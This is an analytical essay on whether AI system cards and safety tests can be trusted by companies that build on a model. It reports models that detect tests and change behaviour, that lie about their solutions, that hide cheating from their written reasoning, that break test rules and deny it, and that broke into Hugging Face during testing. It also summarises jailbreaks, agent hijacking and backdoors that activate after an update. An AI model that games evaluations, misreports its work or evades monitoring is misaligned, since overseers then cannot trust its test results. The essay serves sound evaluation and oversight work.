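Many safety results are counts of failures in repeated trials. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). A developer that sees no failures in 1,000 representative trials can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the chemistry company's students ask 20,000 questions a month, a model that passed every trial could still fail on about 60 of them.

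The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A developer may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of 50 basic questions than from 50 trials, and 50 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The rule does not apply to a deliberate attacker, who looks for the requests that fail. OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after the model's release, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

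### What a missing test means

System cards also leave tests out, and it is hard to know what an omission means. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst about silent sellers if sellers can prove the quality of their goods but cannot lie about it. The best seller discloses, so buyers lower their opinion of everyone who stays silent. The best of the remaining sellers then gains by disclosing too, and so on, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure. If this reasoning held for AI models, an integrator could treat every missing result as a bad one.

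The argument fails if buyers cannot tell whether a seller has any result to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a defective model and the test never errs. If everyone knows that all 100 ran the test, the 80 with good results publish them, and the 20 silent developers are the defective ones. If only half ran it, 40 publish good results and 60 stay silent. Of those 60, 10 are hiding a bad result and 50 never tested, and 10 of the untested developers also have a defective model. The chance that a silent developer's model is defective is now 20 in 60, or 33%, which is higher than the original 20% but far below the 100% in the first case.

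A developer may also be silent because it hasn't finished writing its safety report. Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Until then, an integrator couldn't tell whether Google had found a problem or was just slow.

Drug trials show how much selective reporting can hide. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what later appeared in journals. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. This comparison was possible only because the FDA had a list of every trial. Integrators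 generally have no such list of the safety tests a developer has started. California's SB 53 narrows this gap only for catastrophic risks.

### Why a defective model might pass

Weak elicitation makes tests understate dangerous capability, because a model can easily do less in a test than it is capable of but can almost never do more. Meta's researchers published a set of hacking tests in 2024 on which leading models did poorly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, then gave GPT-4 Turbo, one of those models, a debugger and other tools that a human expert would use. The model's score on one group of tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00. GPT-4 Turbo is obsolete, but a developer can still mistake a poor set-up for a safe model. In a report on whether its models might sabotage their users or developers, Anthropic (2025) said that it lacked "high confidence" in its elicitation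 of the relevant capabilities.

The developer also chooses the tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, checked how well one of the company's regular system-card tests had predicted its models' behaviour after release. The test, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real user requests that led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The test predicted the direction of change in seven of them, about as many as guessing would. For extremist content, it found no failures in either GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, but the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. That is still rare, but an integrator comparing the two system cards would have seen no change.

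Running several versions of a test and reporting only the best result can weaken the evidence as much as choosing a bad test. In the earlier example, a defective model passed a sound test 30% of the time. It would pass at least one of three independent versions about 66% of the time, which is close to the 70% assumed for weak testing. Whether a score counts as a pass also depends on the threshold the developer sets. Claude Mythos 5.1 did more than twice as well as human experts on a virology test, but an integrator can't tell from the score alone whether that makes the model too dangerous to release.

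Time pressure makes these problems worse, since testers with less time run fewer trials and put less effort into elicitation. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of the months they once had. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from both faster releases and the rising cost of computing power. Longer testing has its own risks, though. Axios also reports that in July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

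Commercial incentives can bias a report without anyone lying. A failed test may delay a product, so staff have a reason to check the test for mistakes. They seldom check passed tests as closely, so over many tests they correct more false failures than false passes. Competition can also change the standard a developer applies. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

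Even someone with no commercial stake in a model can easily explain away a bad result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat. The model seemed almost unbelievably honest, and the few runs the automatic grader flagged looked like bugs in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the model had been lying about its solutions, describing them as using numbers slightly but significantly different from the ones in its code.

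### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. It threatens the inference from a passed test to safe behavior in the integrator's product, because a model that behaves well only in tests will pass them and then misbehave in the product. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly met emissions limits during tests but exceeded them on the road.

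Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The format often showed that a record came from a test, for example when a question looked like an exam question or asked for a file called solution.py.

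A model that can spot a test when asked might not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", which means thinking about how it will be graded or overseen. They found it in 62% of the records from tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) and 76% of those from tests for cheating, compared with 0.12% in real use. In earlier work on the o3 model and its successors, OpenAI found that such reasoning increased during training meant to improve capabilities, which suggests the problem will not go away by itself. In December 2026, OpenAI again warned that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that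 Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

It is less clear how much the awareness changes behaviour. Peralice measured this by adding one line to a task on which Fable models often cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative, but an effect as large as Fable 5.2's would turn many failures into passes.

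Anthropic publishes a related figure. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous author cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because an integrator who reads the 43% figure knows to trust the other results less but cannot tell how much less.

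Models still misbehave even when they are obviously being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic search for hidden "flags" in computer systems under strict rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each. When asked about it afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. So a test that a model can recognise may still find faults, but an integrator should give more weight to the faults it finds than to an absence of faults.

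### A training accident at Google

Developers often look for evaluation awareness and cheating in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or just as often but mentioned it less.

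In October 2026, Google described a case in which the second kind of change happened by accident. A training process penalised a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

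Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalised run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A developer that made the same mistake without noticing could honestly report that it had found less cheating through monitoring, even though the model was cheating more.

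### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose testing models on real conversations, which are much harder to tell from real use. They take past conversations with a released model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate it finds becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026.

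The method largely solves the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Content, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
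| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Most forecasts in the study came within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of 13 large changes in prohibited content, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. But it did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the study's main statistical test found no overall advantage. Among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on eight, and these are the cases in which an integrator most needs a warning.

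The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute this to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the real set-up, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which is plausible but untested. They accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

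The researchers registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then replaced them in April after improving the simulation. The final forecasts were therefore not made entirely before release, although nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The researchers later found two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and correcting these errors made their method look worse. Few system cards contain predictions that a reader could check in this way.

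For the chemistry company, the main drawback is that the sample came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. It excluded API traffic, so it contained no conversations from products like the company's. With its users' permission, the company could replay past conversations through a new model before switching. It would probably learn more about its own product this way than from OpenAI's forecast.

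Even very large samples can miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Their check for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 used about 700,000 real replies and could rule out only those occurring more than about 29 times per million. Developers still need dedicated tests for weapons and other extreme risks, and all the earlier difficulties apply to those tests too.

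### What happened when others checked

The best-known check of a supplier's figures for a predictive model comes from medicine. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model although Epic had published little about how well it worked, which put them in much the same position as an integrator today.

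Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the model rates a random patient with sepsis as being at higher risk than a random patient without it. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

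Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The definition mattered a great deal. In 2024, another Michigan team found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time if it could use data from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from data showing that doctors already suspected an infection. The model still helped in a randomised trial in one Cleveland emergency department, where patients got antibiotics sooner if their doctors and pharmacists received its alerts. Epic's score could therefore overstate or understate the model's usefulness, because it didn't measure what hospitals wanted to know.

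In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following their standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but generally resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, which a company selling a chemistry assistant would have wanted to know.

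The two companies' tests broadly supported what OpenAI already believed about its own models, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's internal testing. But the comparison was rough. One of OpenAI's tests replayed attacks that people had devised against OpenAI's own models, so it probably favored Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. By the time the results came out on 27 August, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.

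Even so, a check like this is valuable because a second team is unlikely to have all the same blind spots. In the illustrative example, a model that passes the weak developer's test still has a 15% chance of a serious defect. If the model then passes a sound, independent test run by an outsider, the chance falls to about 5%. Repeating the developer's own flawed test would barely lower the 15% chance.

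Governments and independent testers have sometimes reached different conclusions from the developer. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI says its engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The government team combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

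An outside tester can get a different result even when the developer's report was accurate. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI, which built the test, got about 10% from the version released the following April. Epoch used a later set of problems and probably less computing power, and OpenAI had changed the model after the announcement. FrontierMath tests capability, so a developer wants a high score, but a safety result could fail to reproduce for the same reasons.

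### The case for developers testing their own models

Even so, developers are often the best people to run the tests. They can switch off safeguards, read the model's full reasoning and compare versions from different stages of training. Williams and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this access helps. When they used a public collection of old ChatGPT conversations instead of OpenAI's recent private data, their typical error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. For the kinds of misbehaviour where graders normally read the model's reasoning, hiding it raised the error with public data from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although that difference could be due to chance. Outsiders can do useful work without this access, but it will usually be less accurate.

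Developers also find problems that a test before release would miss, because their staff use new models first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained to work on long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that none of the existing pre-deployment tests had captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company turned the incidents into new tests and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. An outside evaluator with a week's access would probably not have seen these failures, because some of them emerged only over long tasks.

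Developers do publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI disclosed the pause, and Google disclosed its training accident. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic released it with a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. An outside reviewer may have its own incentives, but its published criticism still helps readers check the company's argument.

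Such admissions are some of the most useful evidence an integrator can get. A developer has little reason to invent a failure, and in the Bayes example a reported failure was about equally strong evidence whether the tests were weak or sound. But admissions don't reveal what the developer has left out, and a company could build a reputation for candour by admitting to minor problems. When the chemistry company compares two suppliers, it should be wary of preferring the one whose system card reports fewer failures. A card that lists several failures, with the number of trials behind each, may well describe the safer model, because the other developer's tests may have been too weak to find anything.

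## Is the model that was tested the model the integrator receives?

Once the chemistry company has chosen a supplier, it sends requests to a model name and assumes that the system behind the name is the one described in the system card. Providers change that system often, and no major provider publishes enough information for a customer to check the assumption.

### What can differ

A served model consists of weights, hidden prompts, filters, routing and settings, and a provider can change any of them while keeping the model's name. The most obvious change is to a newer set of weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced DeepSeek's model name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A provider can also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Of the seven hosting companies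 in the study, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

Hidden prompts can change through sabotage or by mistake. Three times in 2025, X users got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). The explanation was rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. Routing can go wrong too. The same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

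Buying through another company adds further differences. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so an integrator that reads OpenAI's system card and buys from Azure may see different refusals. Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September. Unofficial resellers are riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to leading models. It directly audited 24 endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) and found that some gave answers matching a different model from the one on sale.

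The tested model sometimes differs from the released one even before release. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final version, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that some dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but it means no customer receives the exact model behind those figures.

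### Why providers change a model in service

Most changes have ordinary causes, such as faster software, new hardware, lower costs or a gradual rollout to some customers first. But when someone publishes a new jailbreak, the provider has to change the filters or the model quickly, and few integrators would want it to wait for a full round of tests. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too agreeable and withdrew it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell which version they had.

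Providers could give customers more control over filters. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform that never alters a deployed filter. It runs old and new versions side by side, so engineers can test a patch on live traffic and return to the old version at once if the patch causes trouble. A provider with such a platform could let an integrator stay on an older filter, but the integrator would remain open to the attack the patch was meant to stop. The chemistry company would probably benefit more from prompt notice of a filter change than from the right to refuse it, because with notice it could check at once whether the assistant still answers ordinary questions.

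### Version names and fingerprints

A model name can be an alias, such as gpt-4o, which points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, or a pinned name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which refers to one fixed snapshot. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied offer names with a version or date, but only five document that customers can pin a snapshot, and only two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has also used undated names for fixed snapshots, so a missing date does not always mean an alias.

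A provider that offers a pinned model name promises not to replace the model. That promise usually doesn't clearly cover the filters, hidden prompts or hardware, and the customer has only the provider's word that the weights are the same.

OpenAI's API has also returned a "system fingerprint", a short code for the backend configuration that handled the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something had changed on its side. The code covers more than the model name does, but OpenAI has never published exactly what it represents.

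Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint stays stable. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them pinned, with the same settings and from the same account. They collected 11,600 fingerprints for each name, or 69,600 in all. The number of different fingerprints per pinned name ranged from 37 to 163. For all six names, the most common fingerprint accounted for less than a fifth of the responses.

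An integrator that treated every new fingerprint as a warning would therefore get warnings constantly. But the study does not show that the models' behaviour changed, because a fingerprint might differ merely because a request reached a different group of servers. There is some evidence that the models were stable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a sensitive test to monitor 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025 and detected no changes. One of those endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which returned 129 fingerprints in the later study. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

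### The missing chain of custody

A chain of custody is a documented link between the exact model version tested and the one served. Abraham and Bucknall looked for one by scoring nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about matters such as versions, change logs and safety evaluations. They used only public documents and ordinary API access. One author assigned the scores and the other checked the evidence. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

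Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but readers usually could not connect those results to a served version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which dated version produced the scores. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also request. Even there, an outsider could not confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name matched those in the tests. Confirming this would require something like signed evidence from the provider's hardware.

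The scores measure what companies disclose, so a developer with a low score may still keep careful records in private. But better public links between the tested model and the delivered one are possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same deployment later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the files the hash identifies.

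*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reached the same conclusion after reviewing the documents of seven developers and six hosts. It also reports four small experiments on replies that steer the user to safer ground without refusing, differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and changes over 30 days with randomness turned off. Behaviour could vary in all four respects, but nobody could trace a difference to its cause without knowing which version had answered.

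The paper shares its main criterion and much of its vocabulary with *Silent Updates*, and their samples probably overlap, since only a limited number of companies develop or host leading models. An integrator should not treat their findings as independent. Neither Ristea nor Mavroudis co-wrote *Silent Updates*, and they collected their own measurements, but only from OpenAI, which is also in the *Silent Updates* sample.

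Regulators often require developers to report a "material" or "substantial" change without defining it. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large change in capability or refusals would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents. Any change to a component such as a prompt, filter or router would go into a public log. The log would help the chemistry company most, because it would not depend on the provider deciding whether a change matters. It would be the hardest to get, since providers change these components all the time and some entries could help attackers.

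### What an update does to old test results

Even if a provider announces every update, old test results may be weak evidence about the new version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of testing a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after its next update.

The proof relies on two models being able to answer every question identically but respond differently to training. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1, so nobody can distinguish the two versions by asking questions. Suppose each version is then trained for one step, with a step size of 0.01, on a single example whose input is 1 and correct output is 0. The first version's output falls from 1 to 0.98, while the second's falls from 1 to 0.

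The theorem replaces the two weights with two matrices, which gives an adversary enough freedom to make one harmless update produce a chosen forbidden answer. It makes several assumptions:

- The update is a single step of gradient descent, the standard training method, with squared error as the measure of mistakes.
- The update changes only a two-layer linear section at the end of the network, at least two units wide, and leaves everything before it frozen.
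- The model makes at least some error on the training examples.
- The sum of the examples' internal representations, weighted by the errors, is not at right angles to the representation of the forbidden question, and the first of the two layers does not map both onto the same line.

Bakman and colleagues say that the argument extends to other measures of error. They also built such models by training two small ones, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to misbehave after an update. On one set of harmful requests, the smaller model gave safe responses 95.4% of the time before the update and 8.5% after one update on 32 harmless examples. The same update only lowered the original model's rate from 97.5% to 97.3%. An update on maths problems mostly failed to trigger the misbehaviour.

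The researchers do not claim that ordinary training produces models like these. An integrator therefore has little reason to expect a sudden collapse when an honest developer updates its model, but the old test results can't rule one out. The obvious remedy is to test the new version, which the theorem does not prevent.

An update might also break a filter that worked with the old version. Some filters read the model's internal representation of a text, a long list of numbers, instead of the text itself. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple filter of this kind to recognise toxic comments, then shifted the numbers to imitate an update. The filter's score fell from 0.85 to 0.5, no better than random guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched confidence alone could easily miss the failure.

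The result is weaker than it sounds. Sahoo and colleagues describe the shift as about 2% of the representation's length, but their formula for random noise adds that much to each of 896 numbers, which comes to about 60% of the length. They also report that the filter does little better than guessing at their largest setting when every representation shifts in the same direction, which is puzzling because a shift common to all comments should hardly affect how a linear filter ranks them. None of the shifts came from a real model update. Their advice to retrain such filters whenever the model changes is still sensible, and an integrator can ask whether its developer does so.

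### Tests for a changed or substituted model

The simplest test is to keep a fixed set of requests and rerun it. *RADE* (2026) suggests recording whether the system answers, declines or passes each request to a human, and then calculating the share of outcomes that differ between versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome for request *x* under version *t*. If the chemistry company reruns 400 questions and 20 outcomes change, *D* is 5%, and its chemists can read those 20 answers. Some outcomes will change by chance, so the company should first run the set twice on the same version. *D* also doesn't count cases where the assistant still answers but now recommends the wrong gloves, so the chemists have to grade some of the cases whose outcome didn't change too.

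Other tests are cheap enough to run every hour, but they show only that something has changed. Before a model produces a word or part of a word, it gives each candidate a probability, and some APIs report the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and looked for unusual jumps in these probabilities from one day to the next. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

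The method used by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. They search for prompts where the model gives two possible first words almost equal probability. Even with randomness turned off, an unchanged model produces both words over repeated requests, because of small variations in the computation. A slight change in the weights tends to make one word clearly more likely, and the other stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

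A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run their own copy of the advertised model and measure how unlikely that copy would be to produce each reply. They first adjust for differences in settings that affect all the replies, then count the replies that still look very unlikely. With 200 requests, the test usually caught a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any honest endpoint with ordinary settings. In the same comparison, two older tests caught none of the 10% substitutions.

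| Test | What it needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of requests (*RADE*) | Ordinary access and people to grade answers | Mostly staff time | Problems outside the set |
| Word probabilities (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues) | An API that reports probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | Changes that leave the first word's probabilities alone |
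| Tied first words (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues) | A suitable prompt, which the researchers found for up to 78% of 131 endpoints | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | Changes in models that hide their reasoning, where the first word is not visible |
| Surprising replies (Mei and colleagues) | The advertised model's weights and a suitable graphics processor | Less than $0.16 in fees for 200 requests, plus 2 to 8 minutes of computing | Some close relatives: on long replies with 10% substitution, it caught an earlier Qwen release 69% of the time when one outside provider served it, but almost never when the release came from the developer's own platform |

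If the chemistry company uses a closed model, it cannot run the last test, because it has no copy of the weights. The two hourly tests might work, depending on the API, but they can only detect changes since the company's first measurement. They cannot show whether the version measured then was the one in the system card. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also keep the model's answers to them the same while changing its answers to other prompts.

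The company should also check its contract before it starts. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms, either directly, as Cohere does, or through broader bans on using the service to compete. A chemistry assistant barely competes with its supplier, but written permission would make clear that the tests are allowed.

The hourly tests are also poor at detecting a stricter filter, the change most likely to affect the company's customers. The letter "x" should not trigger a chemical weapons filter, so a provider could make the filter much stricter without changing the probabilities. To detect this, the company's fixed set needs to include many legitimate questions that come close to restricted subjects, such as how to dispose of cyanide waste or which common reagents release toxic gas when mixed.

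## Do results for the model carry over to the finished product?

Even if the chemistry company could prove that it receives exactly the model described in the system card, its students would still be using that model together with the company's instructions, a department's documents and several tools. The company may later train the model on its own examples, add a second model or start selling to schools. Any of these additions or changes can make the model behave differently than it did in the developer's tests.

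### Instructions and documents

Nearly every integrator writes a system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of prompt, including some that stressed direct answers and some that stressed refusal. A refusal rate combines a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones with its overall willingness to refuse, and they separated the two. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

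*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. The prompts affected *c* much more than *d*′. In all 13 models, prompts that stressed refusal produced a lower *c* than prompts that stressed answering. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, the average difference in *c* would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. If the chemistry company tells its assistant to be careful, it should expect more refusals of ordinary chemistry questions too. The evidence comes mostly from open models, because the three leading closed models were tested on only about 30 requests each.

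The assistant also looks up documents and reads them before answering, which is called retrieval. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open models harmful questions along with Wikipedia articles. When one of the articles contained the answer, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of correct answers rose from 6.4% to 41.3%. Articles on the same topic that lacked the answer had mixed effects, and unrelated articles made every model safer. The documents seem to have mattered mainly because they supplied information, and an assistant that searches the chemical literature will find plenty of such information.

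### Tools and permissions

The evidence closest to the chemistry company's product comes from Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They put four OpenAI models into five scientific "harnesses", the prompts and software that let a model use tools and work in steps. They sent 50 requests for ways to make a compound more harmful, three times each, and counted how many got at least one harmful answer. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 2% without a harness, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. In the other two harnesses, it barely changed from 2%.

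DrugAgent raised the rate less for later models, by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6 Luna and zero for GPT-6 Luna. But GPT-6 Luna was still vulnerable to an attack that keeps rewording a request based on the model's earlier replies. The attack worked on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% in the five harnesses. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. They also used GPT-5.5 to grade the answers and had no chemists check whether the harmful advice would work.

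Some tools also let a model act. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models tools for jobs such as transferring money, opening patient records and changing students' grades. With tools available, the models took a forbidden action on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in ordinary chat, depending on the model. The requests in the tool tests also named the tools to use, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference.

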